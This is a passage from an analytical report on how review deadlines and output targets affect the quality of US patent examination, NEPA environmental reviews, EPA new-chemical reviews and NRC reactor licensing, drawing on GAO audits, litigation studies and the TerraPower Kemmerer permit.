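GAO reissued its audit in September 2025 with a response from USPTO, which accepted all eight recommendations. USPTO also argued that it must balance quality against time and cost. It said that an invention can lose its market while the inventor waits for a "perfect quality" patent, and that longer examination would require higher fees. GAO agreed that timeliness matters. The audit did not make its own estimate of how many patents are faulty.

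The office's argument that examiners have enough time was less convincing. In a letter that GAO reproduces, the office pointed out that more than 45% of examiners exceeded 103% of their output goal in fiscal year 2023, while fewer than 6% fell below 88%. But an examiner can reach an output goal by searching less. Examiners in all six focus groups also said they did unpaid work to keep up, although GAO did not measure how common this was.

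The office had stronger evidence in its central reviews. The number of non-compliant actions they found fell from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in 2023, after the office gave examiners more time. If reviewers checked about 12,000 actions each year, the error rate fell from roughly 23% to 17%. Lenient reviewers would have lowered both rates, so the fall is more reliable than either rate, provided reviewers did not become more lenient over time. The fall is consistent with Frakes and Wasserman's finding that examination time matters, but the office also introduced new search tools and changed its rating system during those years, and it had not tested which change caused the fall.

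### Whether the 2026 rules fix the scores

The plan for fiscal year 2026 still gives output and quality equal weight, but it doubles in-depth reviews to at least four a quarter, which could make a difference. The table shows the results for an examiner who issues 140 actions if the old formula and limit still apply.

| Actions reviewed | Actions with a clear error | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
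| 8 | 8 | 5.7% | Pass |
| 16 | 9 | 6.4% | Pass |
| 16 | 10 | 7.1% | Fail |
| 16 | 16 | 11.4% | Fail |

An examiner with average output could now fail, but one with errors in nine of 16 reviewed actions would still pass.

It is unclear whether the old formula and limit still apply. USPTO's October 2025 slides presenting the plan give the new output thresholds but no error-rate formula or limit for quality. The slides list several changes to the quality rating, but a new formula is not among them, which weakly suggests that the old one remains.

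Dividing by the number of actions reviewed would remove the main flaw, although 16 reviews would still give only a rough estimate. An examiner who makes errors in 16% of actions would have about a 6% chance of showing no errors in 16 random reviews and about a 10% chance of showing five or more.

The slides also let supervisors choose any action for an in-depth review, so they may still pick ones that make the examiner look good. With about 9,000 examiners, the new minimum adds some 72,000 in-depth reviews a year. If supervisors get no extra time for these reviews, they may do each one less thoroughly.

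Meanwhile, the pressure for output has grown. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026) reports that the office cut its backlog from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, partly by requiring more work from each examiner and reducing training. The average wait for a final decision rose by 11% over the same period, which was possible because the backlog includes only applications waiting for a first decision.

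The examiners' union, former officials and others warned GAO that these measures could drive examiners away and lower the quality of their work. If quality does fall, the supervisors' scores may barely change. The central unit's random reviews are more likely to detect the decline, especially if the unit starts checking its compliant findings, as USPTO has agreed to do.

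## Time and page limits on US environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 sets no environmental standard that a project must meet. This makes a mistaken approval harder to define than in patent law, which sets a standard for every patent. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects that they carry out, fund or permit, to consider alternatives, and to publish their findings before they decide. An agency that has done all this may still approve a harmful project. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The nearest equivalent to a mistaken patent approval is therefore a project approval based on a review that missed a serious effect.

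Most actions need little review because they fall under "categorical exclusions", types of action that agencies have listed as normally having no significant effect. These cover about 95% of cases or more. About 4% need an environmental assessment, a short document that examines whether the effects might be significant. If the agency finds that the effects would not be significant, the project can go ahead. Otherwise it must prepare an environmental impact statement, which happens in 1% of cases or fewer. The agency publishes a notice of intent, a draft statement for public comment, a final version and a record of its decision.

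### The limits Congress set in 2023

NEPA had no statutory deadlines until June 2023, when the Fiscal Responsibility Act gave agencies one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement. The Act also limited assessments to 75 pages and statements to 150, or 300 for a proposal of "extraordinary complexity". Citations and appendices do not count towards the page limits.

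The time limit for an environmental impact statement runs from the earliest of three dates: when the agency decides that one is needed, when it tells an applicant that an application for a right-of-way is complete, or when it publishes the notice of intent. An agency that cannot finish in time may, after consulting the applicant, extend the deadline by as long as it needs.

The penalty for missing a deadline is mild. Agencies must tell Congress each year which deadlines they missed, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines*. The project's sponsor can also ask a court to set a new schedule. The Congressional Research Service describes one of the first attempts to do this. Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a mine in Montana, sued in February 2024 to enforce the two-year deadline. In August the court held that the claim was premature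 because the government might still meet the deadline or extend it. The agency issued its statement in June 2025 and the case ended. If other courts agree, sponsors will be able to sue only after an agency has missed a deadline.

Conservation groups tried to join the case, but the court refused, partly because Congress did not seem to have intended this right for them. People who think a review was rushed must wait for the final decision and then challenge it under general administrative law.

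### Review times and page counts since 2023

Environmental reviews have become faster. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees NEPA, reports in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) that final statements issued in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the notice of intent. It calculates that this was 28% less than in 2020, which implies a median of about 3.1 years then. The 2023 law can explain only part of the fall, since at least half of the statements issued in 2024 must have begun before it passed. Hochman's *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) records that the council had also set similar limits by regulation in July 2020.

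C3 News Magazine reports, using the same council's data, that only 39% of the statements completed since the law passed met the two-year deadline. This figure is not a fair test of the law either, because some of those reviews had already run for more than two years when Congress set the limit. Others began after the law passed in June 2023 and finished by the end of 2024, so they took at most 19 months and could not have missed the deadline.

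The best evidence on length comes from *NEPA by the Numbers*, a September 2026 study by Zapatka and Landau for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. They analysed a collection of federal documents that includes about 32,000 energy reviews, and counted every 500 words of main text as a page. The table shows the results for energy reviews decided after the law passed.

| Document | Share |
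|---|---|
| Assessments within the 75-page limit | 83% |
| Impact statements of up to 150 pages | 32% |
| Impact statements of 151 to 300 pages | 33% |
| Impact statements of more than 300 pages | 35% |

Between 32% and 65% of statements complied, depending on how many of the middle group were complex enough for the higher limit. The median length of a statement fell from 260 pages before the law to 212 after. Assessments hardly changed in length, probably because most were already short enough, so their 83% compliance rate is not evidence that the limit worked.

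Zapatka and Landau did not measure the quality of the documents, so it is unclear whether the missing 48 pages were padding or analysis that somebody needed. They also counted reviews by the date of the decision, so many of the later ones began under the old rules.

### Ways to meet a limit without a faster review

An agency can do much of the work on a review, such as studies of alternatives, before the public notice that starts the clock. Alex Herrgott, who ran the federal Permitting Council in President Trump's first term, called this a "starting block loophole" because it hides how long a review takes, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*. Herrgott said that agencies no longer do this under the second Trump administration. His account is reasonable evidence that the practice existed, but official timelines cannot confirm that it has stopped,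 because the federal data do not show how much work agencies did before the notice (Ruple and Race, 2020, *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*).

Early work can also make reviews more efficient. In a "tiered" review, an agency first studies a whole programme or region and then relies on that study when it reviews each project. For low-carbon energy and related projects, Zapatka and Landau found a median of 593 days for a tiered impact statement and 1,087 days for a standard one. The samples were small, and the comparison leaves out the time agencies spent on the first study. Still, total work may fall if ten projects share one regional study, whereas moving a single project's studies ahead of its notice does not reduce the work.

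The second method is to move material into appendices, which have no page limit. Agencies have an obvious incentive to do this, but there is little evidence that they do. Long appendices were common before 2023, so a long appendix now doesn't show that an agency moved material to meet the limit, and Zapatka and Landau did not count appendices. A bill reproduced on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, would require the Council on Environmental Quality to report page counts with appendices included, separately for the periods before and after the 2023 law. If agencies are moving material, main texts should cluster just below the limits while appendices grow.

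Moving a table of soil samples to an appendix may make an environmental impact statement easier to read, but moving the discussion of a serious risk there is more harmful because officials and the public may read only the main text.

An agency can also choose a lighter type of review. About 91% of the energy reviews in the Clean Air Task Force study were categorical exclusions, many of them for small or administrative actions that needed no further review. But a deadline gives an agency a reason to apply an exclusion to a project that may not qualify, or to find in an assessment that the effects are not significant. The study counted exclusions without checking whether each was justified, so it cannot show how often agencies do this.

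### Whether hurried reviews lose in court

If haste makes reviews worse, agencies that work quickly might face more lawsuits and lose more of them. Ruple and Race tested the first prediction using ratios that two other law professors had calculated. Each ratio is an agency's share of lawsuits over impact statements divided by its share of all statements, so an agency with a ratio of 1 is sued in proportion to the number of statements it produces.

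| Agency | Median years per statement | Lawsuit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Department of Energy | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Forest Service | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Department of Defense, without the Army Corps | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 6.9 | 0.3 |

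Faster agencies seem to face more suits, but the pattern is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), as Ruple and Race acknowledge in a footnote. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.45 with all eight agencies but only −0.09 without the highway agency. Highways differ from forests and wildlife refuges in many ways besides the time agencies spend on them, so the table is very weak evidence that speed causes lawsuits.

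Ruple and Race also warn that litigation could cancel out any time saved, since the median NEPA case lasts 23 months, but that would take a very large increase in lawsuits. If each suit delayed a project by 23 months, a reform that saved a year on every environmental impact statement would have to raise the chance of a suit by about 52 percentage points to cancel out the saving. Including the time needed to redo a review after an agency loses in court would lower that figure, but probably not enough to make the warning persuasive for an ordinary deadline.

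Adelman and Glicksman, the two professors who calculated the ratios, found little support for the second half of the idea, that faster agencies lose more often in court. In *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, they studied court opinions from 2001 to 2015, including 1,572 from district courts, and found no meaningful differences between agencies in how cases ended. In district courts, plaintiffs were 2.8 times more likely to win under President George W. Bush than under President Obama, 2.5 times more likely in the western Ninth Circuit than elsewhere, and almost twice as likely before a judge appointed by a Democratic president.

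Agencies with similar loss rates may still differ in the quality of their reviews, because plaintiffs choose which decisions to challenge. If environmental groups sue whenever they think they have at least a one-in-three chance of winning, an agency with many weak reviews will face more suits than a careful one but may lose a similar share of them. Adelman and Glicksman expected agencies to comply less rigorously under Bush, so some of the gap between presidents may reflect worse reviews and not only the politics of the judges.

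The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 cases and is much more critical of litigation than Ruple and Race, who support NEPA. The two sets of findings mostly agree. Ruple and Race estimate that opponents sue over only one in 450 NEPA decisions, but that total includes all the routine exclusions. They also found that about 16% of final impact statements from 2001 to 2013 led to a court ruling on the statement's adequacy. *The Procedural Hangover* samples only projects that ended up in court. The median case lasted 19 months, and 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered a remedy. These figures show how litigation affects those projects, but not how likely a typical review is to end up in court.

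Selection also affects comparisons between types of document. From 2005 to 2013, the government won 68% of the rulings on exclusions, 62% of those on assessments and 58% of those on impact statements, according to Ruple and Race. Impact statements are the most thorough kind of review, but they probably did worst because agencies write them for the largest and most disputed projects, so these figures don't show that more study makes a review worse.

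The claim that hurried reviews lose in court is plausible but unproven. A better test would compare similar projects at one agency before and after a change in the time allowed, and include the reviews that nobody challenged.

### Court losses as a measure of environmental error

Even a reliable link between speed and court losses would reveal little about environmental harm. Judges decide whether the agency considered the relevant effects and explained itself reasonably, and they don't check what later happens to the environment. An agency can therefore lose because it failed to explain a correct prediction, or win even though its well-explained prediction turns out to be wrong. The litigation studies have no measure of harm comparable to the safety withdrawals and new warnings that researchers used to judge drug approvals.

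The Smokey Project was a plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres of a Californian forest. According to the Breakthrough Institute, a court halted it in February 2017 because the Forest Service had not looked closely enough at the effects on the northern spotted owl. The agency satisfied the judge with further analysis, the court lifted its order in March 2018, and an appeal court upheld that decision in June 2019. A count of court losses would record an error in 2017, but the case does not show whether the original plan would have hurt the owls.

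In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the entire site. The Breakthrough Institute argues that the lawsuit probably did the owls more harm than the project could have done, though it admits nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. The court's order had also ended more than two years before the fire, so it alone does not explain why the work was unfinished. Even so, delay can damage the environment a review is meant to protect.

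The Supreme Court made court losses an even poorer measure on 29 May 2025, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of north-eastern Utah. A lower court had faulted the impact statement for not fully examining the effects of extra drilling at one end of the route and refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that agencies have wide discretion over which effects to study and in how much detail, and that a flaw in a statement does not necessarily require a court to cancel the project's approval.

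Agencies can now win court cases with reviews that might have lost before. A fall in their loss rate over the next few years would therefore not show that the new deadlines did no damage, because the courts may have become more lenient.

### Interior's 14-day and 28-day reviews

On 23 April 2025 the Interior Department announced much shorter reviews for certain energy and mineral projects, citing the national energy emergency that President Trump had declared in January. The procedures covered oil, gas, coal, uranium and some other sources, but not wind or solar power. In July, Congress also allowed project sponsors to halve the agency's usual time for a review by paying 125% of the review's expected cost.

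| Route | Assessment | Impact statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit, from June 2023 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Sponsor pays 125% of the cost, from July 2025 | About 6 months | 1 year |
| Interior's emergency procedures, from April 2025 | About 14 days | About 28 days |

The emergency limits are about one twenty-sixth of the ordinary ones. The fastest of the 1,161 impact statements in Ruple and Race's sample, completed between 2010 and 2017, took about a year. A reviewer with 28 days cannot survey nesting birds through a season or track groundwater over several months, and must rely on existing data. The public also has less time to comment. Interior planned to take comments on an impact statement for about ten days and did not require its offices to seek comments on an assessment.

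One of the first projects was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in south-eastern Utah. Interior announced the 14-day assessment on 12 May 2025 and approved the mine on 23 May, after 11 days. It was in some ways an easy case, because the company wanted to reopen an old underground mine and Interior expected only three acres of newly disturbed land. The company had also prepared its mining plan before the assessment began, so the 11 days don't include all the work done on the project.

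But the area of disturbed land is a poor guide to the risks of an underground uranium mine, which can also contaminate groundwater and leave radioactive waste rock. Whether 11 days was enough depends mainly on the quality of the existing information about those risks and how carefully the reviewers checked it. The speed of the approval does not show that they missed anything, but it left them little time to collect new evidence if the company's data were incomplete.

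### The case for limits

*The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026), a paper for a November economics conference, concludes that federal permitting substantially hinders infrastructure building. Reviews are long and expensive, lawsuits are routine, and developers consistently report that permitting affects whether and when they invest. Permitting delays solar farms, wind farms and power lines as well as mines and roads. Research on state permitting laws also shows that such rules can impose very large burdens.

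Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total cost. Bagley explains that researchers cannot easily separate the effects of permitting from those of local opposition, politics and project difficulty, and that they never see projects that developers abandoned before proposing them. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Both views could be right, because most federal actions need only a brief review, while the few that need an impact statement include many of the largest projects.

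A two-year limit seems reasonable for many environmental impact statements. A quarter of those in the 2010–2017 sample already took less than 2.2 years, and a deadline gives an agency a reason not to let a file sit untouched. The law also allows extensions, so a complicated project need not get a shallow review. The case for a 28-day limit is much weaker because a review that short has hardly any idle time to remove.

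Page limits address a real problem too. The average final environmental impact statement in 2020 had 661 pages, according to a hearing speaker cited in the Carbon Capture Coalition's *House Natural Resources Hearing on Permitting Purgatory* (2025). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* cites a median of 447 from an earlier government report, so a minority of very long documents probably raised the average. The centre says the risk of litigation is a key reason for the length. Agencies add material in case a judge later asks why they left it out.

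If fear of litigation is the main cause of long reviews, page limits don't address it. Bagley finds that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from the precautions that agencies and developers take against losing in court. An agency that still fears a lawsuit will do the same defensive work and put it in an appendix. The Seven County ruling reduces that fear, so it may save more time than the limits do, but it also removes some of the pressure on agencies to study effects that matter.

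*What's Left of NEPA?* (Farber, 2026) argues that the law has become dramatically weaker in the past three years and questions why reformers want to weaken it further. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide rules in April 2025, leaving each agency to write its own, and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed changes to its procedures in June 2026 (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*). The law may change again soon. In September 2026 four senators introduced the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has sections on the timing of reviews, on lawsuits and on a public tracker for permits. A tracker could show when each review started and finished. To find out whether faster reviews miss more, agencies would also have to compare the predicted effects of finished projects with the real ones.

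## Review clocks for new chemicals and nuclear reactors

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can refuse or restrict new chemicals it considers unsafe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can do the same for nuclear reactors. This gives them more power than an environmental review, which can inform officials of a project's harms but cannot forbid the project. Both agencies are under heavy pressure to decide faster.

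### The 90-day clock for new chemicals

A company must notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical in the United States or imports one. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the agency has 90 days to examine the chemical's hazards and how people and the environment could be exposed to it. The EPA can extend the review by another 90 days, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes that the agency often gets the company's permission to take even longer.

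For the law's first 40 years, a company could go ahead if the 90 days passed without an objection. In 2016, Congress changed the law to require the EPA to make a formal finding about each chemical before the company can proceed. A missed deadline now mainly causes delay, which gives companies more reason to press for a decision.

Companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption from the full 90-day review, and the EPA is supposed to decide on the application within 30 days. Exemption applications of all kinds make up more than half of the yearly workload, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Richard Engler, a chemist at the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, told Bloomberg Law that the core analysis of a low-volume chemical is the same as in a full review.

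### How the backlog grew

Since 2016, the EPA can no longer clear a notice by letting the review clock run out, so unfinished cases stay in the queue. An EPA official told Bloomberg Law that another reason for the backlog of low-volume exemptions was that the agency had stopped separating them from full reviews. Douglas Troutman, who now runs the EPA's chemicals office, blames the Biden administration for putting its effort elsewhere (Kelleher, 2026).

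The backlog has not fallen much under the present administration either. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports 584 waiting cases in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June, a fall of about 2%. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counted 453 full reviews in progress in mid-2026. Of these, 416 had run for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year.

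The council's count makes the EPA look somewhat slower than it is, because it includes cases as late after 90 days even if the EPA has extended the review or the company has agreed to wait. Counting only unfinished cases also exaggerates the typical wait, because it leaves out those the agency decided quickly. Still, 307 reviews have been open for more than a year, which is a serious delay, and some of those chemicals may be safer than the ones they would replace.

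The EPA has set up a process to give long-delayed exemption applications a preliminary decision, using existing staff and money, so the reviewers' hours probably came from other work. Moving staff from the review of chemicals already on sale would add to delays there. Industry and environmental groups both complain of those delays already, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* (2026). Other changes could save time without taking it from other reviews, such as the 13 additional alternatives to animal testing that the EPA approved in June 2026. Troutman also wants Congress to change the law.

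### Scientists who objected to changes in their assessments

In June and August 2021, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a non-profit group, complained to the EPA's Inspector General on behalf of four scientists who had worked in the agency's risk assessment division. A fifth scientist also complained. The scientists' main allegations, reported in *EPA Scientists Said They Were Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals* (Lerner, 2024), were that managers had encouraged them to delete evidence that chemicals could cause cancer, miscarriage or neurological problems, and had sometimes deleted it themselves.

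The scientists also said that managers had punished them for objecting. One alleged seven acts of retaliation, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024). Four took place in 2019 and 2020, after the scientist disagreed with managers and alleged harassment. The other three took place in 2022, after the complaints to the Inspector General.

In September 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the five scientists for expressing differing scientific opinions, which broke the agency's scientific integrity policy. It found that in one case managers had also broken the federal law that protects whistleblowers. The inspectors did not substantiate the other two scientists' claims. PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) reports that managers lowered the three scientists'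 performance ratings, withheld awards, passed them over for new positions and moved them out of the new chemicals division.

Truthout reports that supervisors told the inspectors the scientists had been overly cautious and some of the chemical companies' criticisms were valid. The supervisors may have been right about some of the chemicals, since an assessor can overstate a risk. But an overstated risk would justify overruling the assessment and recording the reasons, not punishing the person who wrote it. One manager defended a performance rating by pointing out that they had adjusted it after the scientist objected, and that the agency did not yet have guidance on scientific disagreements. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) amended parts of its report in response but kept its conclusions.

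The findings concern how the scientists were treated. They do not establish that any assessment was wrong or that a chemical later harmed anyone.

### Whether deadlines caused the pressure

The backlog may have contributed to these events, but the evidence is only suggestive. One supervisor told the inspectors that scientists "were expected to make compromises to complete the new chemicals assessments", which suggests that the need to finish cases played some part in the disputes. One of the scientists testified that managers had assigned them to new chemicals because of the organisation's needs, although the EPA had hired them for different work. This would be consistent with a shortage of reviewers.

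PEER's *Updates on Investigations* goes further and claims that officials understated the risks so that companies could rush chemicals onto the market. However, managers who thought the scientists too cautious, or who gave too much weight to companies' complaints, might have behaved the same way without a backlog. There is strong evidence that managers punished scientific disagreement, but much weaker evidence that deadlines made them do it.

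Even so, the case gives some support to a concern from the 2003 survey of FDA reviewers. Inspectors could then only suggest that staff might avoid disputes that slowed a review, but at the EPA three reviewers were penalised for engaging in such disputes.

### The 2024 law and the 2025 order on nuclear licensing

The NRC already had target dates for its reviews, but they were not binding. A 2019 law required it to publish a schedule for each type of application and to report certain delays to Congress. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 changed those reporting requirements and cut the hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the reduced rate at $154, compared with $337 for other applicants. Industry fees pay for much of the agency's work, as they do for drug review.

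On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, with a focus on balancing safety against the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy. The NRC was to replace its schedules with fixed deadlines for final decisions, with at most 18 months to approve or refuse the construction and operation of a new reactor and at most a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Limits on fees would enforce the deadlines, and the clock could stop only if the applicant was at fault.

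### What the NRC's rules require so far

At the start of December 2026, the fixed deadlines were still not in force. The NRC had left them to a future rule. In the meantime, it had shortened its schedules to 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for a licence renewal. The order limited the time for the whole decision, but these schedules cover only the staff's final safety evaluation. They start once the staff have accepted an application as complete and end before the commissioners vote.

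The NRC was also late with the rewrite. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to finish by the order's deadline of 23 November. By September the agency expected to publish more than a dozen of the final rules in 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

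The fee limits took effect on 1 October 2026. The NRC caps the fees for each application based on the hours and outside contracts it expects the review to need. It can raise the cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a problem that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that will add substantially to the delay or the work. A safety problem that no diligent applicant could have foreseen would not qualify, so the NRC would have to continue the review without charging for the extra hours. The cap would therefore limit the NRC's fees when more checking was most valuable.

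Some commenters on the proposal feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants might respond slowly on purpose. The NRC disagreed and said the caps would encourage staff to identify important safety issues early. Both effects are possible, and it is too early to know which is stronger. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) objected that no law provides money for work beyond a cap. The NRC replied that existing law lets it deal with such overruns, which it considers unlikely.

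The NRC expected fees for individual services to supply $188 million (23%) of the $819 million it had to recover in the 2026 fiscal year, so a few overruns would hardly threaten its budget. A review team could face more pressure than the fees alone would create, because managers also follow each schedule through dashboards and quarterly reviews. The NRC based the standard caps partly on efficiencies it has yet to achieve. It also expected to have about 121 fewer full-time staff directly carrying out its regulatory work, mainly because of resignations.

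Other new rules speed up the steps around the staff's review:

- **Public hearings.** When someone formally contests a licence, the hearing will start as soon as practicable after the NRC admits the objection, instead of after the staff finish their review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) says most hearings should take about a year. Working in parallel can save time without making either process shallower, but objectors may have to argue their case before they see the staff's full findings.
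- **Outside advice.** The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, will concentrate on new technologies and other important safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) links this change directly to the order's timelines. The committee's chairman supports it. The risk is that a design that looks familiar may contain a fault that the committee would have found.
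- **Earlier test data.** Applicants can use results from government demonstration reactors, as long as they identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This should avoid some repeated work.

### A Wyoming reactor permit ahead of schedule

The best-documented fast review is of the Natrium reactor that TerraPower is building in Kemmerer, Wyoming. It is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. The NRC had not issued a construction permit for a commercial power reactor of this general kind in more than 50 years.

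The NRC first planned to finish reviewing TerraPower's application for a Kemmerer construction permit in August 2026, 27 months after accepting it. It later moved the date to June 2026 and then, in July 2025, to the end of 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* reports that the agency attributed the faster schedule to frequent contact with TerraPower and its own consideration of the president's order. The staff finished a month before the final target date. The measured length of the review depends on which start and end dates are used.

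| Start of the clock | To the end of the safety review, 1 December 2025 | To the permit, 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower applied, 28 March 2024 | 20 months | 23 months |
| NRC accepted the application, 21 May 2024 | 18 months | 21½ months |

By the NRC's measure, the review took about 18 months. If the order's limit had applied, the final decision would have been more than three months late. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the plant. The 18 months also exclude years of discussions before the application, when TerraPower resolved many of the NRC's questions, which probably helped a great deal. Nobody formally contested the permit, so the case is a poor guide to how long a contested one would take.

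The NRC's safety review of the Natrium reactor cost 11% less than budgeted, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. That percentage does not show how many hours the reviewers spent or which checks took less time than expected. *Full Speed Ahead* (Madison, 2026) mentions a million staff hours, but these were spent on preparing the project, not on the NRC's review.

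### How the staff saved time

The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) credits the speed of the review to a small core team, frequent audits of TerraPower's work and shorter written findings. The environmental impact statement was about a third of the usual length. The staff also chose which parts of the safety evaluation the agency's lawyers should read, and some chapters had no legal review. This makes sense if the staff chose well, but a legal problem in an unreviewed chapter would be easy to miss.

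The staff say they took no shortcuts on safety, and there is some evidence of real scrutiny. Their questions about earthquakes led TerraPower to change how it would classify and protect some components. They also required TerraPower's subsidiary to put someone sufficiently independent of cost and schedule in charge of quality assurance.

Other details suggest that the final weeks were crowded. TerraPower submitted a revised safety report on 3 October 2025, five days before the advisory committee's first meeting on the application. The company replaced parts of two chapters on 19 November, three days after the committee signed its letter supporting the permit. After publishing the final environmental statement, the staff realised that they had not analysed the effects of one exemption from the rules. They added the analysis to a later document and concluded that it changed nothing. Late changes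 leave less time to notice their consequences, but they happen in slow reviews too, and these do not show that the permit was a mistake.

### Safety questions left for the operating licence

A construction permit does not normally approve the safety of the final design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* supports the permit but lists several issues that will need special attention before the plant can operate.

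One of these is how the plant would contain radioactive material after an accident. Designers of earlier sodium reactors considered an accident in which the core rearranges itself and its power surges, and they specified containment structures with low leakage. TerraPower expects to show that such an accident is too unlikely to include in its safety analysis. It plans to use a series of barriers with higher permitted leak rates than earlier designs. The advisers thought TerraPower could probably justify this later, partly because the reactor runs at low pressure and its metal fuel makes a violent power surge less likely.

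Other questions concern sodium fires, which are hard to fight, and whether natural circulation will cool the reactor as well as predicted. The advisers also noted that the preliminary safety report did not discuss the uncertainties in some complex calculations or how much safety margin remained. The risk assessment at this stage covered faults such as equipment failures but left out earthquakes, internal fires, floods and high winds.

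TerraPower also has seven research tasks to complete. One concerns how sodium would react with molten salt if the heat exchanger between them leaked. The advisers described that exchanger as one of the least mature parts of the plant. Three of the permit's six conditions require reports on this kind of research.

This two-stage process predates the new deadlines. The NRC's rules have long allowed it to issue a construction permit while research continues, if the remaining questions can reasonably wait. A deadline for the first stage, however, gives reviewers a reason to defer more questions to the second. TerraPower expects to finish the research before it completes construction, which could be as late as February 2031. If a test goes badly near the end, the company may have to alter a mostly finished plant, and the NRC will be under pressure to accept a cheaper solution. But requiring every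 answer before construction would delay a low-carbon power station for years, and some answers may be easier to get once the design is complete.

### What each agency's record can reveal

The EPA investigations include testimony about particular disagreements between reviewers and their managers, which the statistical studies of drugs and patents could not provide. However, five complaints cannot show how often managers changed assessments across hundreds of cases, and they leave out changes that people accepted without objecting.

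The NRC's documents explain the technical reasoning behind the Kemmerer permit in much more detail. But the staff wrote their paper to support issuing the permit, so it is unlikely to record whether any reviewer felt rushed. The evidence of pressure at the EPA came from complaints to its Inspector General, who is part of the agency but investigates independently of its managers.

Decades of safe operation would not show that a reactor's review had been thorough enough either. Suppose a hurried review raised the yearly chance of a severe accident tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000. The plant would still have a 99.96% chance of avoiding one over a 40-year licence.

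The operating licence review should give better evidence sooner. If TerraPower can answer the remaining questions without major changes to the plant, the staff were probably right to defer those questions. If it has to rebuild important parts, the early permit will have saved less time than it seemed.

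## When speed targets weaken a review and when they do not

The regulators differ in how they enforce speed, what happens to unfinished cases, and how anyone would learn of a mistake. English emergency departments, which have a four-hour limit for each patient, are a useful contrast.

| Body | Kind of target | Penalty for missing it | Default outcome | How errors come to light | Strength of evidence | Effect found |
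|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | Deadline for each application | Bad publicity, risk to fees | Drug stays off the market | New warnings and withdrawals, often years later | Strong on timing, disputed on safety | Approvals bunch at the deadline; possibly more safety problems |
| Patent office | Output quota and hours per case | Lost bonus or job | Patent, unless the examiner finds a ground to refuse | Foreign decisions, lawsuits | Strong | Less searching, more mistaken grants |
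| Environmental reviews | Time and page limits | Report to Congress, possible court order | Project waits | Lawsuits, mostly about procedure | Weak | Faster, shorter reviews of unknown quality |
| EPA, new chemicals | 90-day clock | Complaints from companies | Chemical waits | Staff complaints | Weak | Backlog; unclear effect on accuracy |
| NRC, reactors | 18-month schedule, fee caps | Unpaid extra work | Reactor waits | Later licence review, accidents | Very weak | One early permit |
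| English emergency departments | Four-hour limit | Fines, managers' jobs | Patient keeps waiting | Deaths within weeks | Fairly strong | Shorter stays, fewer deaths, some gaming |

### Conditions that seem to matter

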